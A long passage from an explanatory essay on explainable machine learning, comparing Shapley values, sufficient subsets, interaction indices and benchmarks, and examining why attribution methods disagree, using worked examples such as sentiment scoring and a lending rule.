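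*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) organises existing methods by these three treatments. It calls the results *pure*, *partial* and *full* effects, and combines them with three rules for removing features: fixed baseline, marginal and conditional. SHAP's variants all give partial effects but differ in their removal rules. Occlusion, which blanks out one feature at a time, gives full effects with a fixed baseline. The scheme also covers groups of features and measures for a whole dataset, but it doesn't cover counterfactuals, and LIME fits only partly.

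Pure and full effects are also much cheaper than exact Shapley values, since each takes only two entries of the value function.

Fumagalli and colleagues illustrate this choice with a language model that scores sentiment from −1 to 1. The model scores "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at about 0.81, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" has a negative pure effect but positive partial and full effects, because it interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Whether "but" appears to raise or lower the score therefore depends on how much of these interactions we attribute to it. In a model of Californian house prices, they found that median income explains almost none of the variation in predictions by itself, but much more when we include its interactions with latitude and longitude.

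The removal rule can also change these comparisons. With four strongly correlated features, Fumagalli and colleagues found that under the conditional rule, all the full effects were small, but even a feature that the model ignores had a large pure effect. This is the same pattern as in the earlier example of a feature and its copy.

### A cancellation that both explanations miss

Another of the beer-review models that Camburu and colleagues describe gives an overall score. It adds the scores for appearance, smell and taste, and limits the total to the range from −1 to 1. For "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste.", the sum is 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. Their published Shapley values differ somewhat from the ones that follow from the printed rules:

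| Word | Published value | Value from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| "good" | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| "bad" | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| "smell" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "appearance" | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| "taste" | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The published minimal sufficient subset, {amazing, appearance}, suggests that the model didn't use smell and taste, although it used both. The weights show that "good" and "bad" affected the score, but neither column shows that "good smell" and "bad taste" cancel exactly. Both columns also make appearance and smell look several times as important as taste, although the model treats all three aspects alike.

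Camburu and colleagues argue that a reader who has both explanations can work out that the effects of smell and taste seem to offset each other. The set shows that "amazing appearance" is enough for a score of 1, and the weights show that "good" pushes the score up and "bad" pushes it down.

This inference is reasonable but not certain, because the model caps the score at 1. If we replace "bad" with "peculiar", which counts for −0.3, the sum becomes 1.3 and the model reduces it to 1. {amazing, appearance} is still sufficient, "good" still has a positive weight and "peculiar" a negative one, but smell and taste no longer cancel out. We can check whether they cancel by running the model on only the words for smell and taste. In the original review, "good smell" scores 0.6, "bad taste" scores −0.6, and the four words together score 0. In the altered review, the four words score 0.3.

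### Adding interactions to the list

Interaction indices assign numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. For AND, each single feature gets 0 and the pair gets 1. For OR, each single feature gets 1 and the pair gets −1. A positive number for the pair means the features' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative number means their effects partly overlap.

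The complete list of pieces keeps all the information, but it has 1,023 entries for ten features. Most indices therefore cover only groups of features up to a chosen size. Sarpong and Commey describe one of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, which equals the ordinary Shapley value when the limit is one feature. With a limit of two, it has 55 entries for ten features and 5,050 for a hundred.

An index that stops at pairs still has to put the larger pieces somewhere. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) recommends another family, *n-Shapley values*, for showing synergy and redundancy that single Shapley values hide. For x2, the two indices divide the −0.1 that belongs to all three words differently:

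| Feature or pair | Shapley–Taylor | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| "nice" | 0.7 | 0.717 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.617 |
| "very" | 0 | 0.017 |
| "nice" + "good" | −0.633 | −0.65 |
| "good" + "very" | 0.267 | 0.25 |
| "nice" + "very" | −0.033 | −0.05 |

The two indices differ much less than the three lists of single weights do, and both show that "nice" and "good" largely duplicate each other. A third option, the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, uses the numbers that best reproduce the whole value function when errors are weighted by Shapley's weights. *TT-FSI* (2026) calls it the principled choice when accuracy matters, but hard to compute. For x2, it gives the same numbers as the n-Shapley column.

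Even an interaction value can be ambiguous if we look at it alone. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares OR when both inputs are 1 with AND when only x₁ is 1. Suppose that a removed feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The pair's interaction is then −0.25 in both cases:

- OR at (1, 1): 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25
- AND at (1, 0): 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25

In each line, we take the output with both features, subtract the outputs with only x₁ and only x₂, and add the output with neither. The Shapley value of x₁ is also 0.125 in both cases, but x₁ is unnecessary in OR because x₂ does the same job, and it has no effect in AND because x₂ blocks it.

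Oh distinguishes OR from AND by also measuring what the other features do without x₁. In OR, x₂ raises the expected output by 0.25, so x₁ is labelled "redundant". In AND, x₂ lowers it by 0.25, so x₁ is labelled "gated". The other labels are inactive, standalone, amplified and reversed. On eight real datasets with six model families, between 45 and 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. This suggests that, in trained models, features with similar SHAP values often play different roles, although the share depends on how large an effect must be to count.

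In tests with known answers, interaction values alone never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, while Oh's labels identified them about three quarters of the time. However, the same labelling rules worked about as well with Shapley interaction values when these were combined with the weights of the remaining features. The improvement therefore comes from using more numbers, not from how they are estimated.

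Labels also lose information. With a blank review as the background, Oh's rules label "good" in x2 as redundant because the other words still score 0.7. That label leaves out the fact that no set of words without "good" scores 0.9.

### Showing more sets, or a second list

Listing all the minimal sufficient subsets also distinguishes AND from OR, because AND has one, {x₁, x₂}, and OR has two, {x₁} and {x₂}. Finding one such subset, called an abductive explanation, takes only one check per feature, but there can be many to find. Ten features can have up to 252, the limit given that no minimal subset contains another.

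A complete list also describes only the result we ask about, so the list for x2's score of exactly 0.9 leaves out "nice". For the overall beer review, the printed rules allow two more minimal sufficient subsets, {amazing, smell} and {amazing, taste}, because the model attaches "amazing" to another aspect when "appearance" is missing. None of the three sets contains "good" or "bad", so even the full list doesn't show the cancellation.

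When there are few features, two lists of weights can recover the entire value function. For x2, the pure effects are the outputs for each word alone, and subtracting each full effect from the score of 0.9 gives the output for each pair. The score itself is the only other output. With ten features, the same approach gives only 21 of the 1,023 numbers. Comparing the two lists is still a quick check for interactions, since any difference between a feature's pure and full effects proves that it interacts with at least one other feature. Equal effects are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because several interactions can cancel.

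These additions give people more to read, and someone has to combine the results correctly. Camburu and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether people benefit from seeing Shapley values and sufficient subsets together.

### Explaining one region at a time

GRANITE, the method that Herbinger and colleagues use to reduce disagreement between removal rules, can reduce interactions in the same way. Suppose a model returns 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all the data, the pure effect of x₁ is zero and its full effect is 3x₁x₂. If we explain the cases with x₂ = 1 separately from those with x₂ = −1, the pure and full effects are both 3x₁ in the first group and both −3x₁ in the second.

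The interaction now appears in the description of each region instead of in the weights. Within each region, x₂ is constant and gets no weight, so a reader who sees the weights without that description would think x₂ is irrelevant. The weights and descriptions together are easy to understand when there are few regions. In the bicycle data, GRANITE separates working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single average curve would hide this difference.

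Herbinger and colleagues measured how much the pure and full effects still disagreed after each round of splitting, using three types of model:

| Largest number of regions | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 26–30% |
| 4 | 10–12% |
| 8 | 3–4% |

The method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If they change smoothly, it may need many regions, which makes the explanation long again. One can avoid this by keeping interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more. For the bicycle data, one split by working day is then enough, and the explanation shows how hour and temperature interact in each region. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of data points, so Herbinger and colleagues worked with 1,000 points.

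### Models designed to explain themselves

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box models. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would amount to the same model, so a simpler explanation has to be wrong on some inputs. She also disputed the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data is a table with meaningful columns.

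The review model is fully interpretable, yet its feature-based explanations still conflict. On Rudin's view, anyone who can read the four rules doesn't need weights or sets. This works for a short list of rules, because reading them directly loses no information. But a much larger model needs some kind of summary, even if people can inspect every part of it, and a summary with one weight per feature would still leave information out.

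Some models produce that summary themselves. In the selector–predictor models that Camburu examines, one part selects words and the other bases its answer only on those words, which then serve as the explanation. However, as with L2X's selector and surrogate, the two parts can learn to use the choice of words as a code for the answer. In Camburu's example, the selector picks only "very" from a review that contains "very good", and the predictor has learned to return 1 when it receives "very". The explanation omits "good", although the model gives 0 to a review that contains "very" but not "good". Running the whole model again on only the selected words would reveal the problem. Such models can also treat words whose effects cancel out inconsistently, selecting them in one review and omitting them in another.

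A much larger example is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the developers argue that explanations added after training are unreliable because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. It gives a model no reason to respond sensibly to missing words or to organise its internal state into meaningful units. They therefore annotated the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and built a layer of concepts into the model. The score of each possible output word is exactly

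the sum of the concepts' contributions + a remainder,

and the model reports the remainder too. The developers put its average benchmark performance within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This is their own comparison, but it is some evidence that the design need not make a language model useless for ordinary tasks.

They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept may also contain more than its name suggests. In their example, a variable labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender, so its contribution would be numerically correct but its description incomplete. The sum also applies only to the last step. Words can interact while the model forms the concepts, and the sum does not show which words had to occur together.

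Steerling-8B gives each input word a leave-one-out score, computed by replacing that word with a mask. These scores are more trustworthy because the model was trained with masks, but when either of two words in a prompt is enough to produce the output, as in a logical OR, both still score 0.

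## Whether tests with known answers can pick a winner

Researchers usually compare explainers on a test whose answer they already know. They write a model by hand, or generate data from a rule and train a model on it, so that only certain features can matter. They run each explainer and check whether it finds those features. Two common scores are *recall*, the share of the important features that the explainer returns, and *precision*, the share of the returned features that are important.

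Whoever writes the answer key has to decide what "important" means. Suppose the model is OR, both features are present, and the key lists both as important. An explainer designed to return one minimal sufficient subset might return {x₁}, which is correct but has a recall of only 50 per cent. A Shapley explainer returns (0.5, 0.5) and gets full marks. If the key listed only x₁, the Shapley explainer's precision would drop to 50 per cent and the subset explainer would get full marks. A leave-one-out explainer scores both features 0, so it would do badly with either key, even though it, like the other two, computes exactly what it was designed to compute.

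### XOR, orange skin and switch

The L2X and INVASE papers compared their explainers with Shapley methods on artificial tasks that include XOR, orange skin and switch. In the XOR task, the label depends on whether two features match. In the orange skin task, it depends on how far several features together are from zero. In the switch task, one feature decides which group of other features determines the label. According to Camburu and colleagues, these tasks happen to suit both targets.

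For XOR, Shapley values, leave-one-out scores and sufficient sets all identify the same two features. Suppose the model returns 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and an absent feature is treated as a fair coin. For the input (1, 0), the expected output is 0.5 if we know neither feature or only one of them, and 1 if we know both. The Shapley values are therefore 0.25 each, the leave-one-out scores are 0.5 each, and the only sufficient set contains both features.

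A small version of the switch task gives a different result. Suppose the model returns a if s = 1 and b if s = 0, and all three features are 1. If we again treat absent features as fair coins, the Shapley values are 0 for s, 0.375 for a and 0.125 for b. Under an answer key that lists s and a, the features the model used, these exact values would count as wrong because b ranks above s. The explanation {a, b} would also count as wrong, although those two features guarantee the output whatever s is. The published task has more features and continuous values, so we can't tell from this example how often such conflicts occurred there. But the two targets can differ on switch tasks, so the claim that the comparison was fair needs checking for this task.

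### Deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only them

Other tests don't need an answer key. They take the features that an explainer ranks highest and run the model either without them or with nothing else. ERASER, a benchmark published in 2020 for explanations of language models, uses both versions. For a set R of highlighted words,

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R),

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R).

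A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the score falls when we delete the highlighted words. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone preserve the score. These are the results for three pairs of words in x2:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "good", "very" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "nice", "good" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
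| "nice", "very" | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The minimal sufficient subset, {good, very}, wins on sufficiency, which rewards words that were enough for the prediction. The two words with the largest Shapley values, "nice" and "good", win by a wide margin on comprehensiveness, which rewards words that were necessary as a group. So even when a benchmark reports both scores, there is no overall winner for x2 unless someone decides how much each score counts.

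Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics and sorted them into 41 families. They also cite several studies that found many such metrics unreliable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) repeat a warning that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a favourable metric.

### A network that discards most of its input

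Hand-written models and artificial data may also make the task too easy. On real data, researchers have often assumed that an accurate network behaves sensibly, for instance that a network choosing between a singular and a plural verb must have used the subject. Camburu and colleagues wanted a test that used a real network without this assumption.

They chose a selector–predictor network that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had introduced in 2016. Because the selector's choice of words can act as a code for the answer, Camburu and colleagues filtered the reviews:

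1. Run the network on a review and note which words the selector picks.
2. Run the network again on only those words. Keep the review if the selector picks all of them again, since the score is then the same without the discarded words.
3. Remove each selected word in turn from the predictor's input. If the score, which runs from 0 to 1, changes by at least 0.1, call the word clearly relevant. Keep the review if it has at least one such word.

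An explainer makes an error if it ranks a discarded word above a clearly relevant one. The test doesn't penalise any other ranking, because the relevance of the remaining selected words is unknown.

Camburu and colleagues trained three of these networks on beer reviews, one each for appearance, aroma and palate. The filter removed between 77 and 88 per cent of the reviews and left about 44,600. On average, these had about 145 words, of which the selector picked between 9 and 17, and only one or two were clearly relevant. The results were as follows:

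| Error | Aspect | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A discarded word ranked first | Appearance | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| | Aroma | 14.8% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| | Palate | 2.9% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| At least one error in the ranking | Appearance | 24.4% | 16.8% | 28.9% |
| | Aroma | 32.1% | 13.5% | 31.6% |
| | Palate | 13.9% | 9.2% | 29.8% |

L2X is the only one of the three methods designed to find a sufficient set, yet SHAP made fewer errors on every line. One possible reason is that L2X selects a fixed number of words. Camburu and colleagues set this number to 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, the average numbers that human annotators had highlighted, but the networks selected fewer words.

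They also counted how many discarded words each explainer ranked above a clearly relevant one. For SHAP on palate, they report an average of 9.25 per review, with a standard deviation of 9.70. These figures cannot both be right if only 9.2 per cent of the reviews contain an error, because the faulty reviews would have to average about 100 misplaced words each, which would make the standard deviation at least 29. The other SHAP averages are close to 1, so a misprint seems likely.

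In one palate review, the network based its score only on the word "gorgeous". LIME and SHAP ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first, and L2X left "gorgeous" out of its top 13 words. A person judging by common sense might have preferred "mouthfeel", since the review was about palate.

### What a critic could reject

The 2019 paper states that the discarded words made zero contribution. The filter shows only that the network gives the same score when all of them are removed together. Suppose a selector–predictor network copies the review model and selects "very" and "good" from x2. The review passes the filter, and the test treats "nice" as irrelevant and "very" as clearly relevant. An exact Shapley explainer gives "nice" 0.367 and "very" 0.117, so the test counts its correct answer as an error. In her thesis, Camburu accepts this and says that the test is meant for pointwise explanations. Some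 of SHAP's errors in the table could be of this kind, but the published figures don't show how many.

Words can also cancel each other out, as "not" and "bad" may in "not bad", and the filter then treats both as irrelevant. Camburu mentions this limitation too.

The test can also fail explainers that look for sufficient sets. In the beer review "Tastes good, refreshing.", "Tastes" is sufficient with either "good" or "refreshing". If the selector picks "Tastes" and "good", the third step removes "good" from the predictor's input without letting the selector choose again. The score falls to 0, so the test counts "good" as clearly relevant and "refreshing" as irrelevant. But if we remove "good" from the review itself, the selector can pick "refreshing" and the score stays at 0.6. An explainer that returns {Tastes, refreshing} could therefore fail the test even though its answer is correct.

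Camburu proposes an extra check to make the test fairer to Shapley explainers. It runs the network on only the discarded words and drops the review if the score differs from a blank input's. In x2, "nice" alone scores 0.7, so the check would remove that review. It would miss the beer review, because "refreshing" scores 0 without "Tastes". She left this check for future work, so the published error rates were computed without it.

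Despite these objections, the test has an advantage over most answer keys. It uses networks trained on ordinary reviews, makes its assumed target explicit, and counts an error only where the filter provides some evidence of one. Camburu presents it as a sanity check rather than a complete evaluation, so an explainer that makes no errors may still be wrong about words the test does not compare.

### When "important" means associated with the outcome

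The answer keys so far describe what a model does with its input. Haufe and colleagues argue that for many purposes the key should describe the data instead. They propose the *statistical association property*, which a method has if it gives non-zero importance only to features associated with the outcome the model was trained to predict.

The simplest example has an outcome y and two features, where x₂ is unrelated to y and x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model returns x₁ + x₂, which equals y. Suppose y = 1 and x₂ = 3, so x₁ = −2. If both features average zero, their marginal Shapley values are −2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. So x₂ gets the larger value, although x₂ alone can't be used to predict y.

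A feature like x₂ is called a *suppressor variable* because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model needs the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age therefore helps the prediction even though it isn't associated with the disease.

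Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and SHAP all give importance to suppressors. The conditional removal rule still gives x₂ some credit, because knowing x₂ alone leaves the expected output unchanged, but knowing it as well as x₁ generally changes it. Deletion tests also favour explainers that give importance to suppressors. In the example, replacing x₂ with its average of 0 changes the output from 1 to −2, so an explainer that highlights x₂ looks faithful.

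This matters when someone uses an explanation to draw conclusions about the world. For example, the weight a hiring model gives to a protected characteristic does not by itself show how the model uses it. The model may be using information the characteristic carries about job performance, or it may be subtracting the characteristic's effect from another column, which makes its output less dependent on the characteristic.

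A defender of SHAP can answer that x₂ does affect the model. If we change only the number entered for x₂, the output changes by the same amount, and the marginal rule measures this effect. If x₂ changes in the world while y stays the same, x₁ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays at y. A single weight cannot express both facts. The example therefore shows that people cannot infer from a SHAP value that a feature is associated with the outcome, but it does not show that SHAP miscalculates the quantity it is defined to measure.

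The association property also has a problem, because it is defined for each feature separately. When the label is the XOR of two fair coin flips, neither flip alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both features zero importance, but the XOR test for L2X counts both as correct, so no explainer can pass both tests.

Haufe and colleagues also claim that explaining the model alone isn't enough for the usual purposes, including diagnosing models. That seems too strong, since one of their examples is a developer who wants to remove columns a model doesn't use. Elsewhere they accept that different people need different notions of a correct explanation, and ask researchers to define the problem before designing a method.

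The platform *EXACT* (2024) tests explainers on artificial images with suppressors. In some of these images, a T-shaped or L-shaped pattern determines the label, and smoothed noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated. A model can then use pixels outside the pattern to cancel noise inside it. Explainers often highlight such pixels, which lowers their scores because the answer key contains only the pattern. Some of those pixels could be correct if the key were based on the model's behaviour.

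### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

If researchers derive the answer key from the data and then train a network, the network may learn to use different features. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pairing each dataset with a hand-built network that has one known behaviour, such as a cancellation or an interaction. In most cases, it then compares the explainer's weights with expected weights.

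Some of these tests don't favor any of the views. In one, certain features add the same amount to every class's score, so they never affect the predicted probabilities. Shapley values with a fixed baseline, leave-one-out scores and minimal sufficient subsets should all give these features no importance.

Other tests depend on an assumption about the baseline. Lee and colleagues describe a model that predicts a severe heart condition from the heart rate, and write that a rate of 0 should ideally get a non-zero weight. But if the baseline is also 0, the heart rate contributes nothing to the difference that a Shapley explainer divides among the features. It gets a non-zero weight only with a different baseline, such as a normal heart rate.

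In their Boolean tests, Lee and colleagues provide expected weights for AND and OR, but not for Boolean formulas in general. If the expected weights for OR were (0.5, 0.5), leave-one-out scores of (0, 0) and stand-alone scores of (1, 1) would have the same average squared error, 0.25, even though each correctly describes a different fact about the model.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use leave-one-out scores as the ground truth in their September 2026 framework. It builds on artificial pictures of birds with six parts, such as the beak, wings and tail. The importance of a part is the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures are familiar to the model. This solves the problem of impossible inputs well, but it doesn't make the ground truth neutral between definitions of importance. If either the beak or the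 wings alone were enough to identify a bird, both would get an importance of 0.

For tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature by a hundredth of its range instead of removing it. This measures something close to a slope. Their example has three features between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

At (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.875. Lowering any feature by 0.01 hardly changes the sum and leaves the label the same, so under the exact rule all three features have an importance of 0. The trained network outputs a probability, so its scores may be small rather than exactly zero. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.375 and reverses the label. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/6 each for x₂ and x₃. This key therefore suits explainers that report slopes, and exact Shapley values can be marked wrong under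 it.

The settings matter too. For the bird silhouettes, LIME uses 1,500 altered samples per image and KernelSHAP only 25, so KernelSHAP's result may partly reflect sampling error, which more samples would reduce. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the nine explainers they tested have significant limitations. Their results support this for predicting the effects of these particular changes.

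*AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces another attribution method and compares methods on artificial tables. None did best under all conditions. The paper recommends that automated software let users choose the method and see how accurate each one was in tests, instead of always using one by convention.

### What a failed test can show

A failed test is most informative when it checks an explainer against the quantity the explainer is meant to compute. For example, Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented an attribution method. The program is wrong by the method's own definition, whether or not that method gives the best account of importance. Tests can also reveal errors that count as errors under several views of importance, such as giving weight to a feature that never affects the output.

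For small models, researchers could score every explainer this way, comparing Shapley explainers with exact Shapley values and sufficient-subset explainers with a complete list of minimal sufficient subsets. Both kinds could get perfect scores on x2, but someone who wanted to know whether "nice" mattered would still have to specify what they meant by "mattered".

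## Whether the choice of explanation matters in practice

The review model shows that exact explanations can disagree, but not how often people see this in their work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic attempt to find out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used explainers such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict.

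All but one of the practitioners interviewed said that weights from different explainers are not directly comparable. To judge whether explanations conflicted, most instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One person had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

### How far six explainers disagreed

Krishna and colleagues derived six scores from these answers. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For x2 with k = 2, the top features are "good" and "nice" by Shapley value and "good" and "very" by leave-one-out score, so feature agreement is 0.5. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Two more scores take signs into account, and the last two compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen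 by the user. One of these is the *rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

They then applied LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input to models trained on four datasets:

| Data | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, risk ratings of 4,937 defendants | 7 columns | For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for several defendants |
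| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | 20 columns | Disagreement generally stronger than for COMPAS |
| AG News, sentences from news articles | Words | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs | Regions | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP |
| Photographs | Pixels | Rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

Sampling error can't account for much of this. Krishna and colleagues either ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. For COMPAS, they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of features.

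On the tabular datasets, Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, the same difference that gave (2, 3) and (8, 3) for the model 2x₁ + 3x₂. So at least part of the measured disagreement is between methods meant to compute different things.

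Agreement scores can understate or overstate how much explanations differ. The main COMPAS comparison uses the top five of seven features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 however different the explanations are. Rank agreement can overstate disagreement. If one explanation puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other's order, the two share 10 of their top 11 words but have a rank agreement of 0. Krishna and colleagues read rank agreement below 0.1 on the news data as disagreement about more than 90 per cent of the top features. The explanations do disagree about those features' positions, but their lists may still share many words. Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input, for example, had a feature agreement of 0.61.

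### How practitioners chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions to 25 people, about half of them from universities. Participants who saw a disagreement could choose one explanation or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7.0 per cent.

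About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing one explanation over another concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these common reasons concerned the explanation's purpose. Choosing by intuition also favours explanations that seem plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

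Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule for choosing, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent had no principled method, is based on 12 of these 14 people, so it is a rough estimate. The study's participants said which explanation they would rely on but did not use it to solve a task, so we don't know whether the popular choice would have led to better decisions.

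*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes treating disagreement between explainers as a setting that developers can adjust when they train a model. Training for agreement may spare practitioners some confusion. But two explainers can agree and still both leave out what a particular user needs to know. The training also changes the model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between explanations of the original one.

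### Different answers from the same method

Explanations still vary when everyone uses SHAP. Three preprints from 2026 measure how much SHAP explanations change when someone reruns the explainer, uses another type of model, or retrains the same type.

Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times with the same model, each time drawing a new sample of 100 rows to fill in for absent features. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a collection of borrowers' records, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of the comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0 per cent. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the same feature ranked first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Alice's two explanations, which shared none of their top three features, come from German Credit, so her case seems unusual.

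Explanations for the Give Me Some Credit data vary between runs mainly because the explainer compares the applicant with a different group of 100 borrowers each time. The calculation itself contributes less, since the explainer's budget of 1,024 combinations is enough to cover every combination of the ten features. Using the whole training set would keep the comparison group fixed but require more computation. A compressed summary of the data also makes the runs more consistent, but for this dataset the top three features under the summary differed from those under the full data by more than a reference level in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

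Small changes in features' weights can cause large changes in their ranks. When Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between the lists of weights, the share of comparisons above the reference level rounded to zero, even where the top three features changed often. A ranking alone doesn't show how close the features' weights were.

In a single-author preprint, Thackshanaramana trained five types of model on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP feature rankings only for inputs on which all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two models built from decision trees and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression, a linear method.

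On an income dataset, XGBoost, a program that builds tree-based models, consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation. For logistic regression, the top three features were education, sex and age. An auditor who checked whether sex was among the top three features would flag the logistic regression model but not the XGBoost model. The two models may really use sex to different degrees, so the difference need not be an error.

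Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, but the experiments don't fully separate model type from other possible causes. Logistic regression was somewhat less accurate than the other models, at 0.792 against 0.818 to 0.827. The experiments also used different SHAP programs for the tree-based and linear models, and these programs may treat absent features differently. In a control experiment, two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds gave identical rankings, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that randomness in training plays no part. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed would produce the same model.

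Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between several models that make the same prediction, and flagging the explanation as uncertain if the average is below 0.5. This warning is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the data, but less relevant to an applicant, because only one model made the decision.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, presents a theorem that three properties of a feature ranking conflict when features are correlated: being faithful to each model, being stable under retraining, and ranking every pair of features. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A ranking that places one feature above the other must either change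 between the two models or be wrong about one of them. The only other option is to report a tie, which leaves the pair unranked.

They report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Each ranking covers a whole dataset, so this figure isn't the share of individual explanations that would change. Their comparison with a coin flip is too general. It holds when two features are interchangeable in training, but their lending example uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are different quantities, so one may well rank first more often.

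Their remedy is to average the importance over several models. If Δ is the average gap between two features' importance and σ is how much that gap varies between training runs, they recommend at least

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

models. With a gap half as large as its variation, that is 11 models. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a single model would reverse the order in about 31 per cent of training runs, and the average of 11 models in about 5 per cent.

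The average doesn't describe any single model, though. If a lender uses one of the 11 models, its applicants need an explanation of that model. If the lender instead bases its decisions on the average of all 11 scores, the averaged Shapley values are correct for that average score, by Shapley's additivity axiom.

### A loan refused for two reasons

A simple lending rule shows why the choice of explanation can matter even without noise, retraining or rival models. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant earns at least 40,000 euros and owes no more than 10,000. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 15,000 fails both tests. We use someone who earns 50,000 and owes 5,000 as the baseline, and write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

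With both values from the baseline, the output is 1. As soon as we enter the applicant's own income or debt, it is 0. The usual explanations follow from these outputs:

| Explanation | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | {income} is one | {debt} is another |
| Contrastive explanation | Must change together with debt | Must change together with income |

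All four are correct, and this is the overdetermination of the forest fire with money in place of lightning. But each can mislead somebody.

The applicant wants to know how to get the loan. If the lender reports only {income}, she may spend two years finding a better-paid job and then be refused again because of her debt. The Shapley values cover both problems, but like those for AND and OR, they don't show whether she has to solve both or only one. She needs the contrastive explanation together with the amounts, which are at least 10,000 euros more income and at least 5,000 euros less debt.

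An auditor may want to know how often the debt limit keeps people from getting loans. Suppose the lender gives one sufficient subset for each refusal and chooses {income} whenever it can. The debt limit then appears only in the explanations for applicants who earned enough, and the auditor underestimates how many applicants it affects. Listing every sufficient subset for each refusal would prevent this.

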